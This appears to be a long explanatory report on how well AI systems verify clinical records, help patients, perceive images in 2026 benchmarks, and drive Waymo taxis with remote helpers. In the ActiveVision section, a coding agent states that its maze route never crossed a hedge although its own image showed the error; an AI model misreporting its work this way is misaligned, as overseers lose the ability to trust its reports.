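Software can check a summary against the record it came from. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford project, breaks a summary into statements, searches the patient's notes for up to 50 relevant facts per statement, and has a language model label each statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". The team tested it on summaries for 100 patients from a Boston hospital, with three clinicians labeling each of about 13,000 statements. The patients' doctors wrote half the summaries and an AI model wrote the other half.

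HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports that in the published version the checker agreed with the clinicians' labels on 93.2% of statements, while agreement between clinicians was at most 88.5%. These figures overstate the checker's advantage. The researchers compared the checker with the majority vote of three clinicians, which cancels out individual slips, but compared the clinicians with one another. The two percentages also come from different units of text. In the 2025 preprint, the checker's best score was 92.7% on whole sentences. On single claims, where clinicians reached their 88.5%, it scored 88.8%.

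Most statements in AI-written summaries are true, so a checker that approved everything would agree with clinicians most of the time. A checker needs to be tested on the doubtful statements, but clinicians disagree about those. When at least one of three clinicians marked a claim "not supported", agreement among the three was only 34%. The figure is low partly because a single dissenting vote was enough to include a claim. Even so, the disagreement makes it hard to judge any checker on the statements where a hospital would want its help.

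The checker can still be useful. One AI-written summary stated that a patient with an infected bile duct needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but the nurses had recorded that the tube was for a procedure. Because the patient did have a breathing tube, a tired doctor would find the mistake hard to spot.

Checking by hand is also slow. Three of the clinicians labelled each of the preprint's 13,290 statements, which took 1,618 hours in total, or about 2.4 minutes per label. At that rate, one person would need nearly two and a half hours to check an average IP Insights summary. The patient's own doctor would be faster, but no hospital will pay for anything close to that much time, so in practice "the doctor reviews it" must mean that the doctor reads the summary and looks up whatever seems odd.

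The evidence on how well that works is discouraging. NYU Langone Health tried an AI summary tool on 100 general medicine admissions. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that residents, doctors in training, edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of the physician-written ones, yet the senior doctors reviewing the notes found more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of AI and physician-written summaries from a Dutch hospital and found little difference in overall quality, but both reviewers trusted the AI summary in 85.3% of cases and the doctor's in 95.5%.

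### What the doctor knew and never recorded

Chung and colleagues name two limits of their checker that a better model would not remove. The checker treats the record as the truth, so it will confirm a statement that matches an old error, even if a later note corrects it. It also checks only what a summary contains, so it can't detect omissions.

Many statements in the doctors' own summaries had no support in the notes. Clinicians who checked the summaries against the notes agreed on only 73.3% of the doctors' claims, compared with 88.5% of the AI-written ones. Some of this is because the data mainly covers intensive care and lacks notes from other wards. But Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, a description of the same data, add that staff don't write down every bedside conversation. A doctor can include what a family said on Tuesday in Friday's summary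 even if nobody wrote it down, but the software has only the notes.

Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: LLM-Produced Discharge Summaries Comparable to MD-Produced Ones* reports on a comparison of AI and doctors' summaries for 100 hospital stays. The AI summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies, but the doctors' summaries were just as likely to contain "hallucination-type errors". The researchers suggest that some of the doctors' errors were undocumented information that the doctor knew, though they allow that doctors may also have misremembered. Foo and colleagues had the same problem when they marked GPs down for unspoken knowledge.

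When a fact is missing from the record, someone has to ask for it, and usually the person to ask is the patient.

### Patients who describe their own case

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomized study from Oxford, tested how well people assess medical symptoms with a chatbot's help. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each of 1,298 British adults received one or two scenarios, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose an action on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

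| | Names a relevant condition | Chooses the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Model given the full written case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots chose the right action about as often as the control group and were worse at naming a condition.

Only part of the drop from 95% to 34% came from having to get facts from people instead of from a page. Bean and colleagues found that the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition at some point in the conversation in about 69% of cases, on average across the three models. So roughly 26 points of the drop occurred because the model never got the facts or misunderstood them. Another 34 or so occurred because users didn't adopt a correct suggestion. Chatbots typically offered about two conditions, of which about a third were correct, and users were poor at picking among them. Software that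 acted on its own conclusion would avoid the second loss, but it would have to do the picking itself.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Some users asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed what the chatbot considered. One user deliberately withheld details to test it. Two users described the signs of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The chatbot told one to get emergency care but wrongly told the other to lie down in a dark room, even though it had the facts it needed.

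These people were acting out symptoms they read off a screen, which are easier to report than real pain, and they had less reason to try hard than real patients. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would surely do better on the written cases. Even with the full case, the models chose the right action only 56% of the time, so reasoning still limited that half of the task in 2024. It is much less clear that newer models have closed the gap between the written case and the conversation, since the stiff neck would be missing from any model's input if the person didn't mention it.

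### Teaching a model to ask

When a record doesn't mention whether a patient has a stiff neck, a doctor asks. *MediQ* (Li et al., 2024) tested whether models can do the same. Each model saw only the start of a medical exam case and could get the rest by questioning a simulated patient. Simply telling the models to ask questions made their diagnoses worse. They did better when they had to estimate their own confidence before deciding whether to ask or answer, but still worse than models given the whole case from the start.

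Simulated patients in such tests are also too helpful. When Bean and colleagues repeated their study with language models in place of the participants, the models named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The scenarios that were hard for the models also did not match those that were hard for people. A developer who tunes a model's questions on simulated patients may therefore be addressing difficulties that real patients don't have.

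Some missing facts are easy to predict. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026) describes a 23-year-old woman who asks a chatbot whether a retinoid is safe for her acne. The answer depends on whether she is or might become pregnant, because retinoid tablets can cause severe birth defects, but she may not know to mention it. The paper illustrates how GPT-4o could help her rewrite the question to include such facts. A checklist could do the same for any drug with a known danger, but it wouldn't help with a fact nobody thought to list.

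### Two doses on one list

Suppose a woman with lupus comes into hospital with pneumonia. She takes mycophenolate, a drug that damps down the immune system, and her record has these entries:

| Date | Source | Daily dose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Specialist's prescription | 1,000 mg |
| 14 April | Family doctor's note | 500 mg |
| 20 June | Hospital's admission list | 500 mg and 1,000 mg, both current |

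A summarizer that picks one has an even chance of being wrong. Too low a dose may let her lupus flare, and too high a dose during an infection weakens her defences against it.

A good model can narrow this down from existing records. The tablets are 500 mg each, so the family doctor may have copied the strength of one tablet instead of the daily total, in which case the two entries don't conflict. If her white cell count was low in early April, a doctor may have halved the dose on purpose, and the model should look for a letter about it. Sixty tablets last 30 days at two a day, so if pharmacy records show she collected the next box after 60 days, she was probably taking one a day. The hospital's software may not have access to those records, which depends on contracts between organisations.

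The patient is the first person to ask about what she took yesterday. "Are you on 1,000 milligrams?" invites a yes, so it is better to ask how many tablets she took and whether she has changed the number lately. If she is too ill to answer, the next person to ask is whoever fills her pill box. Her answer can't settle what she *should* be taking, which is a question for the specialist. If neither can be reached, the software should leave both doses on the list with their dates, and the doctor on duty has to weigh the risks and decide what to give her tonight without a confirmed dose.

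A clinician's slides at the National Academies used notes on a lupus patient to show how notes have changed since scribes arrived. The patient had tried cutting her Cellcept, a brand of mycophenolate, to 500 mg a day, felt more tired, and gone back to 1,000 mg. The older type of note covered her skin, joints and blood pressure in a few lines and didn't mention the dose. The scribe's note included the dose changes and the reason for them, because she had told her doctor while the microphone was on. If she had told nobody about going back to 1,000 mg, a note of 500 mg would have been correct on the day a doctor wrote it and wrong a few weeks later, with nothing in the record to show the change.

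Very few of those questions need a doctor to ask them. A phone agent could call the pharmacy, and perhaps the patient, if it gets her name right. But the specialist's answer is a prescription, and the law requires somebody to be responsible for it.

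## How well AI models see: the 2026 tests

A photograph of a patient's pill box could answer a question about her dose that her record leaves open, if the software reads the label and counts the empty compartments correctly. Models now read print about as well as people do, but it is less clear how well they count. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7% on counting in one set of 2026 tests and 27.5% in another, and both scores are probably accurate.

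### Six models on 55 tests

Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, ran six general-purpose models, each from a different company, on 55 existing vision tests, which they sorted into 34 abilities. Astra came first in 32 of the abilities. They took the human scores from figures published by the tests' creators, so the people being compared with the models can differ from test to test.

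| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Spatial relations in flat images | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Mathematics problems with a picture | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Questions about driving scenes | 80.8 | 88.1 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Microscope images of tissue | 23.8 | 82.0 |

Astra matches people at much of what a clerk does with scanned forms. Paying a second person to read the forms is worthwhile only if that person misreads different words than the model does. The 22-point gap in visual recognition (identifying what is in a picture) matters more for wards and shops. The microscopy score is averaged across cell types, so rare types count as much as common ones. Software built for the task scored 57.1.

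Rasheed and colleagues conclude that the models have advanced further in interpreting a scene than in measuring it. When Astra had to find the object in a room that a sentence referred to, it succeeded 73.8% of the time, compared with 46.5% for the best earlier model and 95% for people. Its errors in estimating the distance to each point in a picture were about 40% larger than those of specialized software, and its errors in rebuilding a scene in three dimensions from several photographs were 2.3 times as large. In tissue samples, it could outline a cell nucleus accurately but misidentify its type.

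Weak precision can also produce invented content. The researchers asked Astra, paired with an image generator, to brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley. The result looked like a good photograph, but four pins had become five, extra pins stood on an empty lane, and the lane number and the words on a banner had changed. Clinical scribes similarly filled in an inaudible name with a specific one. A shop that brightened its night-time camera footage this way would be storing false evidence.

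A general model can call specialized programs to help it measure, such as one that outlines each object before the model counts them or one that estimates distances. Rasheed and colleagues found that letting Astra use tools could improve its results while adding 4% to 20% to the cost, whereas longer reasoning cost up to 13 times as much, sometimes for a small gain. Tools help more in a warehouse that needs the dimensions of a box than at a reception desk, where nobody can say in advance what to measure.

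### Tests made of easy questions

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 visual puzzles that people solve with little effort. The puzzle types come from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. In one puzzle, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the question is which item goes in which bin. Google's Gemini 3 Pro described the cup's line running down the left side and along the bottom, but it switched lines at a crossing and swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core.

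Gemini 3 Pro was still the best model on the test in January 2026, with 49.7%. Sixteen adults with degrees averaged 94.1%. They made no mistakes when counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden behind others, while the best model got 20.5% of those questions right.

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the puzzles to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the three-year-olds but was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. These comparisons are rough because the children came from a single school and answered few questions, but in January they fitted Moravec's 1988 remark about the skills of a one-year-old fairly well.

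*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test called ActiveVision in July. In one task, the model sees a tangled rope with labelled points and must list the points in order, starting from a green "S". People find this easy because they can follow the rope with a finger or their eyes. All three human participants got every item of this type right, and none of the six models tested got any. Across all 85 items, in 17 types of task, the people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, got nine items right (10.6%), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got three.

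An image generator turned exact computer drawings into realistic photographs for this test, and it could have changed a crossing or dropped a point. If it had done so often, the people would also have got many answers wrong, but they didn't. Guessing from the wording doesn't explain the models' few successes. GPT-5.5 got two items right without the pictures, and also two with them when it did no extended reasoning.

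Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,876 questions for *HumanSightBench*, published in November, and kept each one only if three ordinary adults all answered it correctly within a minute. One question asks for the text in a jagged speech bubble in a cartoon, which reads "cirto". GPT-6 Astra and three other models each had three attempts, and all twelve answers were "grito", Spanish for "shout", the word one would expect in such a bubble.

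That mistake comes from knowledge of cartoons, which overrode letters that were plainly visible. The same kind of knowledge lets a scribe correct "fifteen grams" to milligrams. A model that reads unusual words as common ones would do well on most paperwork but badly on surnames with odd spellings.

Astra had the highest score on HumanSightBench, 65.6%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at 63.9%. No model got above 27.5% on counting.

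### Looking again

Zhang and colleagues named their test after active observation, which means looking again at a scene, guided by what the first look showed. A person tracing a rope looks at one stretch, guesses where it goes next, and checks. Most multimodal models receive the image once, as a fixed set of vectors, but they can in principle attend to different parts of it as they reason, so the fixed input alone doesn't rule out something like a second look. The researchers built their tasks so that no short description, such as "a rope with several loops, mostly on the left", would contain the answer, even if it was accurate.

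The models' mistakes look like those of someone working from such a description. On counting tasks they reported too few items, and they missed a larger share as the picture became more crowded. When asked which parts of two panels differed, they usually answered that nothing did. On the three tasks that required following a route in order, they typically went wrong within the first step or two, and across 18 runs no model finished a route. The test gives no credit for a partly correct list, so even a model that got each of ten steps right 90% of the time would complete only 35% of routes. But the models went wrong too early for the strict marking to explain their failures.

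More reasoning barely helped. GPT-5.5's score rose from 2.4% with no extended reasoning to 10.6% at its highest setting, which cost nearly a hundred times as much per item. For Fable 5, spending 31 times as much per item made no difference. Drawing the answer instead of describing it didn't help in Chen and colleagues' experiments either. They asked image generators to mark the solution on the puzzle, and the best, Google's Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3% of 280 puzzles and none of the mazes.

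Writing code seems a more promising way around the problem, since a program can follow a line pixel by pixel. Zhang and colleagues gave the 85 items to three coding agents that could write and run their own vision programs.

| | Items solved | Time per item | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5 | 50.6% | 14 minutes | $7.63 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 37.6% | 12 minutes | $2.74 |
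| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 24.7% | 15 minutes | $4.23 |
| People, without tools | 96.1% | 34 seconds | |

Code worked best for comparing shapes, because a program can cut out a template and measure how well it fits elsewhere. It helped little with following routes, where two of the three agents solved no more than 3 of 25 items. All the agents failed every question about how many separate loops a tangle contained.

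The programs often failed on realistic textures. In one picture of a network laid out on cobblestones, the agent's program mistook the cracks between the stones for the network's lines, and the agent counted 12 enclosed areas instead of 10. In a hedge maze, a program treated a shadowed piece of hedge as a path and joined two unconnected openings. The agent had an image of the resulting route in which the error was visible, but it said the route never crossed a hedge.

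An agent therefore needs reliable sight to notice when its vision program has failed. Even if the method worked, at fourteen minutes per picture it would be too slow for most purposes in a busy institution.

Training can improve a model's second look at an image. Yao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Beyond Screens*, taught two of Alibaba's Qwen models to crop part of an image, enlarge it and inspect it before answering. They used computer screenshots because it is easy to record a button's exact position and check whether the model looked there. The models first imitated successful examples from a larger model. They then practised by trial and error, with a reward for a correct answer and a further reward if their crops covered the target without needless repetition.

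The practice stage added about 3 points for one model and 7 for the other on PerceptionBench, a test that contains no screenshots of this kind. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the model got better at finding buttons but worse on PerceptionBench, so rewarding it for looking in the right place mattered. Yao and colleagues had frozen each model's image encoder, the part that turns images into vectors, and trained only the language model, so the gains came from better use of the same encoder. Cropping still can't show anything the camera didn't record, such as what is behind a curtain that a nurse could pull back.

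### Why one model gets 83% and 27% for counting

| GPT-6 Astra | Tests collected by Rasheed and colleagues | HumanSightBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 98.1% | 58.0% |
| Counting | 82.7% | 27.5% |

Su and colleagues state that they removed the questions models already found easy. That was sensible for a test meant to show developers what to fix, but the resulting scores don't estimate how often a model is right. For example, a model might answer 95 of 100 ordinary counting questions correctly. If a researcher discards 90 questions that current models all get right, the model's score drops from 95% to 50%, or 5 out of the remaining 10. Su and colleagues didn't publish which models they used for screening or how many questions they dropped, so readers can't use the 27.5% figure to calculate accuracy on ordinary questions.

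Su and colleagues' scoring rule, however, can raise scores, because they asked each question three times and counted it as solved if any answer was right. If Astra's three attempts were independent and every question equally hard, its score of 65.6% would imply a single-attempt success rate of only about 30%. If it always gave the same answer to a given question, the single-attempt rate would also be 65.6%. The true rate is presumably somewhere between. A pharmacy that photographs a box once and acts on the answer needs the single-attempt rate, which they didn't report.

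Some of the questions may also be harder than the rules suggest. One asks how many rings in a picture have exactly the same colour as a marked ring, and the answer is 106. Counting that many in a minute while comparing colours is hard unless the rings form a regular pattern. Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. Another question shows a panda hidden in zigzag stripes, an optical illusion that has little relevance to hospital work. The reviewers could also zoom in on the original image, whereas the models received it only once, and two of the eight received it at a reduced size.

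The human scores also need careful interpretation. Only three people took the whole of ActiveVision, scoring between 94.1% and 97.6%. That is enough to establish a gap of 85 points, but it would be weak evidence for a gap of five. The reviewers scored 100% on HumanSightBench because Su and colleagues kept only questions that all three answered correctly. Rasheed and colleagues' survey gives a human score of 94% for counting, which is closer to what an employer can expect from staff.

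The survey's figures are the better starting point for deciding whether to keep a person in the loop, although its selection also favored tests that still challenge the models. The tests of easy questions are more useful for predicting which mistakes will surprise the staff, who would not expect a model that can solve a physics problem to lose track of a rope at the first crossing.

### Telling bad sight from bad reasoning

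Measuring the perception gap is the most direct way to separate errors of sight from errors of reasoning. In *Lost in Perception* (2026), Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues measured it on physics and geometry problems that come with diagrams. They gave five models each problem in several forms, including the question alone, the question with its diagram, and the question with a human-written description of the diagram.

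| Share of problems solved, average of five models | Question alone | With diagram | With written description |
|---|---|---|---|
| School geometry (Geometry3K) | 13.1% | 46.9% | 73.2% |
| Competition and entrance-exam physics (PhysReason) | 28.6% | 28.7% | 39.0% |
| Olympiad geometry (OlympiadBench) | 28.9% | 32.1% | 32.4% |

Poor perception lowered the models' scores by 26 points in school geometry. It had almost no effect on their Olympiad scores, because the models couldn't do the geometry even with a correct description. In physics, the models' average score was the same with and without the diagram images.

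These numbers are out of date because the models are from 2025 or earlier and newer ones reason far better. As models get better at reasoning, bad sight could well cause a larger share of their failures, even as their sight improves too. The best model in this group, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, already showed some of this. Given the written description, it solved 61% of the physics problems it had failed from the diagram, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick solved only 7%.

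The change in the overall score is a safer measure than that recovery rate. In geometry, Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered 54% of its failures, yet its overall score rose only from 65% to 67%, so it must also have failed many problems that it had solved from the diagram. Models give different answers on different attempts, so it would have solved some of the failed problems on a second try with the same picture. A written description can also include part of the reasoning, as the captions did in the study of three-second clips. The human descriptions were evidently not a perfect substitute for seeing, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher in geometry with its own descriptions (71.4%).

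A cheaper method is to have another model read each wrong answer and name the cause. In *Seeing with You* (2026), the grader receives the image, the question, the model's response and the correct answer, and must choose one label from a list that includes perception, reasoning and knowledge. It must choose perception whenever a misreading led to the later mistakes, even if the reasoning also failed. This rule is reasonable, but it raises the share of errors counted as perception. The people who labelled the failed shop calls for *τ-Voice* used a similar rule, recording only the first serious error.

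Another approach is to ask questions that need hardly any reasoning. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote such questions for ten visual abilities in *PerceptionBench*, after studying where models had gone wrong on broader tests. These questions leave less room for bad reasoning, though they can't exclude it.

All of these methods start from wrong answers, but a model can also misread an image and still answer correctly. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu examined a leading model's correct answers to problems that required both sight and reasoning, and found perception errors in 29% of those answers. A score based on final answers would count these as successes. The errors would matter if an officer later relied on the model's description of the scene instead of its conclusion.

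Some failures don't fit either label. In *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026), researchers wrote the opening lines of a model's reasoning for it and included a false statement about the picture. The model could still see the picture, and the questions were ones it could answer correctly without the added opening. With a neutral opening, two of the ten models, Kimi-VL-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-VL, still got 94% right on questions about everyday photographs. With the false opening, both accepted the false statement about three quarters of the time. Stronger models such as Qwen3.5-35B accepted it well over a third of the time.

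These models could see the fact and reason from it, but they didn't look back to check what was already written. This may partly explain why longer reasoning helped so little on ActiveVision, since later reasoning builds on any mistake in the first look. It also suggests that a second model checking the first should receive the image without the first model's notes.

### How fast the gap is closing

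BabyVision has the best series of results. Chen and colleagues measured 49.7% for the best model in January 2026. In February, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* reported that the model of that name scored 52.3% when it could write and run code and 43.3% when it could not. By June, LLM Stats' *BabyVision* leaderboard listed Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 at 68.5%, and by the autumn developers were reporting up to 82%. The gap with the adults' 94.1% shrank from 44 points to 26 and then to 12, halving about every five or six months.

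Progress has been fast, but the scores probably overstate it somewhat. The scores after January come from developers, who choose the settings, and these can matter a lot. For example, using code added nine points to Qwen3.5's score. The questions and answers have been public since January, so later models may have trained on them or on very similar puzzles. Moonshot AI staff also helped to create the test. Kimi K2.6 scored 68.5% on BabyVision but only 42.2% on HumanSightBench, even with three attempts at each question. The tests cover different things, so this gap doesn't prove that the BabyVision score is inflated, but it is a reason not to conclude from a score of 82% that a model sees nearly as well as an adult in general.

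HumanSightBench allows a comparison between two OpenAI models under the same conditions.

| | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,876 | 37.2% | 65.6% |
| Tracing lines | 25 | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| Recognizing characters | 484 | 19.6% | 53.9% |
| Reading charts | 475 | 55.8% | 78.7% |
| Counting | 131 | 10.7% | 27.5% |

The overall failure rate nearly halved from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, but this may overstate the improvement. If Su and colleagues screened their questions with a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, they would have removed the ones it was good at and lowered its score more than Astra's. The differences between tasks are more informative. Failures at tracing lines fell by more than three quarters, although that figure is rough because there were only 25 questions. Failures at counting fell by less than a fifth.

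Rasheed and colleagues' figures also show uneven progress. On visual logic puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was available by May, trailed people by 26.5 points, while Astra trailed by 5.9. The gap was smaller for Astra on counting too (11.3 points against 15.5), and on visual recognition (21.9 against 29.3). The two models come from different companies, so the comparison mixes progress over time with differences between developers.

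Models have been tested on ActiveVision only once. As of early December, nobody appears to have published results for models released since July, including Astra, so the 10.6% is very likely out of date. Fable 5, which got three of ActiveVision's 85 items right, scored 31.1 on finding objects in Rasheed and colleagues' survey, while Astra scored 89.1. Astra's 84% on tracing lines in HumanSightBench also suggests a large improvement in the skill the July models were worst at. But the ropes and mazes in ActiveVision are longer than most lines that need tracing in everyday tasks, and a new model could do much better than 10.6% and still be far from 96%.

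On this evidence, vision in general is not improving much more slowly than reasoning, and models now match people at reading and simple spatial questions. Counting is improving more slowly. A shop can get around this by tagging its stock, which is another use of controlled input. A pharmacist who needs to work out from a patient's photograph how many tablets are left in a packet would still be wise to count them personally.

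## Driverless cars and their remote helpers

General-purpose AI models are still poor at judging distance from a photograph. Driverless taxis avoid the problem by carrying sensors that measure distance directly. The largest American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its cars carry passengers through city traffic with nobody at the wheel, and when the software can't make sense of a scene, it can send a question to a person in an office. American regulators publish Waymo's recall reports, so its failures are easier to examine than those of hospital software.

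### How the car sees

A lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times the echoes. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, to an object 30 metres away and back. Enough pulses build up a three-dimensional outline of the street, even in the dark, but lidar can't tell a red traffic light from a green one. Radar does something similar with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but it works in rain and fog, and the change in an echo's frequency gives an object's speed. Cameras capture colour and print, including signs, brake lights and the flashing lights on a school bus. Waymo's fifth-generation car has 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars. The sixth generation has only 13 cameras and four lidars, so Waymo evidently thinks the older car had enough cameras.

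Software combines these signals with a detailed map made in advance. It labels each object (cyclist, cone, bus), tracks it, and predicts what it will do next. It might give a pedestrian at the kerb an 80% chance of waiting and a 20% chance of stepping out, so the car needs a speed and path that are safe either way.

Prediction requires reasoning as well as perception. A car can locate a bus to within a few centimetres and still misjudge whether it is about to pull away. Waymo said in December 2025 that it also uses a slower model, trained with Google's Gemini, for rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. Progress in general multimodal models, which still trail people on questions about driving scenes, should therefore help the cars.

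### What the helpers control

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person at a distance gives to a driverless vehicle. Waymo's assistants look at the car's camera images and answer a question or suggest a route, while the software steers and brakes. California's draft rules for driverless cars, published by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2025), treat remote assistance and remote driving as separate jobs.

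A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows how driverless cars and their remote assistants divide the work. A child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school, and a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour braked but hit the child, who had minor injuries. There was no time for the car to ask an assistant for help before the impact. According to the NTSB, an assistant in Michigan then called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

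The same limit applies on freeways. A ten-second exchange with a remote helper matters little when a car is stationary, but at 65 miles an hour the car covers about 290 metres in that time. Unless the software detects a problem far ahead or slows down early, it has to interpret the scene without help.

The child is also the clearest case of something the car did not see, since none of its sensors can see through an SUV. But the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, noted that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver would take these as reasons to expect a hidden child. Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour, compared with less than 6 for its car. That estimate assumes the human would have approached at the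 same speed as the car, which is disputed.

### The crash record

Waymo's own analysis covers about 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company says its cars were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply about 185 crashes for Waymo's cars, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

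Waymo estimates the human figure from police crash records and traffic counts in the places where it operates. It adjusts for where in each city its cars drive and adds an allowance for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police. For its own cars, it counts every crash reported to the federal regulator, whoever was at fault. The allowance for unreported crashes is the most debatable part, because a larger one makes human drivers look worse.

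An outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund.

| | Waymo's analysis, injury crashes | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271 million | about 50 million |
| Human crashes per million miles | about 3.8 | 4.06 |
| Waymo crashes per million miles | about 0.7 | 1.28 |
| Reduction | 82% | 68% |

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the IIHS figures, which imply only about 64 Waymo crashes. With so few crashes, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 60% to 76%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* on the motoring site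 Jalopnik, cautions that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than the data for human drivers.

Even the lower figures are good evidence that the cars detect and avoid other road users better than people do. But the cars achieved this record with remote helpers, and nobody has published what it would be without them. The record also counts only crashes, so it omits cases such as a car driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

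### School buses

On most American roads, drivers in both directions must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars recognized such buses and often stopped, but some then set off again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which consists of Waymo's own account, attributes this to a feature meant to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, and to a change Waymo made in August 2025 to how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software could classify a car waiting for a bus as blocking it, and the car would drive on to make room.

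The car's sensors all worked, and its software detected the bus but misinterpreted what the bus was doing. If the same software had been given the correct information, that the bus was staying put while children boarded, it would have had no reason to move. This was a perception failure by the test of whether a perfect written account of the scene would have prevented the mistake.

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and finished updating its 3,067 cars on November 17, 2025. The violations continued, and one had a different cause. On the morning of January 12, 2026, in Austin, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading children. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an assistant in Michigan, who answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. No crash followed. The NTSB's findings are preliminary and don't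 explain why the assistant answered "No".

Here the human helper misjudged the scene, and the software had been right to stop. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it combines two facts, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its lights were off. The assistant also had no earlier knowledge of the scene, whereas a doctor checking a scribe's note at least remembers the patient, though the doctor may still miss errors. The software then let one wrong answer override its reason for stopping. Waiting unnecessarily behind a bus wastes a minute or so, but passing it wrongly could kill a child, so it would make sense to require much stronger evidence for going than for staying.

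Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning, four of them before the Waymo car moved. Still, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record on school-bus violations was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Waymo has maintained that its cars were better than people from the start. Both claims depend on how many stopped buses each kind of driver meets, which is hard to count.

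In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the 2025 update had worked. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, but according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, Waymo reports no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays.

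### Closed lanes and police officers

Overnight road works change a road's rules, and a car has to recognize the change from cones, a sign at a ramp and perhaps some parked trucks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cars that drove into freeway construction zones in spring 2026. Six were in Phoenix, where the cars drove past ramp-closure signs they did not recognize and entered construction zones that had been planned in advance.

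The other seven, all on May 18 in the San Francisco Bay Area, drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes this to the software giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognize the construction zone, or both. Only the second is a failure of perception, and the report doesn't identify which applied in each case. Elliot Slade, a passenger, described a ride that month on Highway 101 to ABC7 Los Angeles: "It went through the cones and then sped up straight away" (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026).

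Waymo kept its cars off freeways until June 25 while it updated the software to recognize construction zones better, give them more weight and slow down when it suspected one. It also made more remote assistance available for cars that entered a construction zone. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9.

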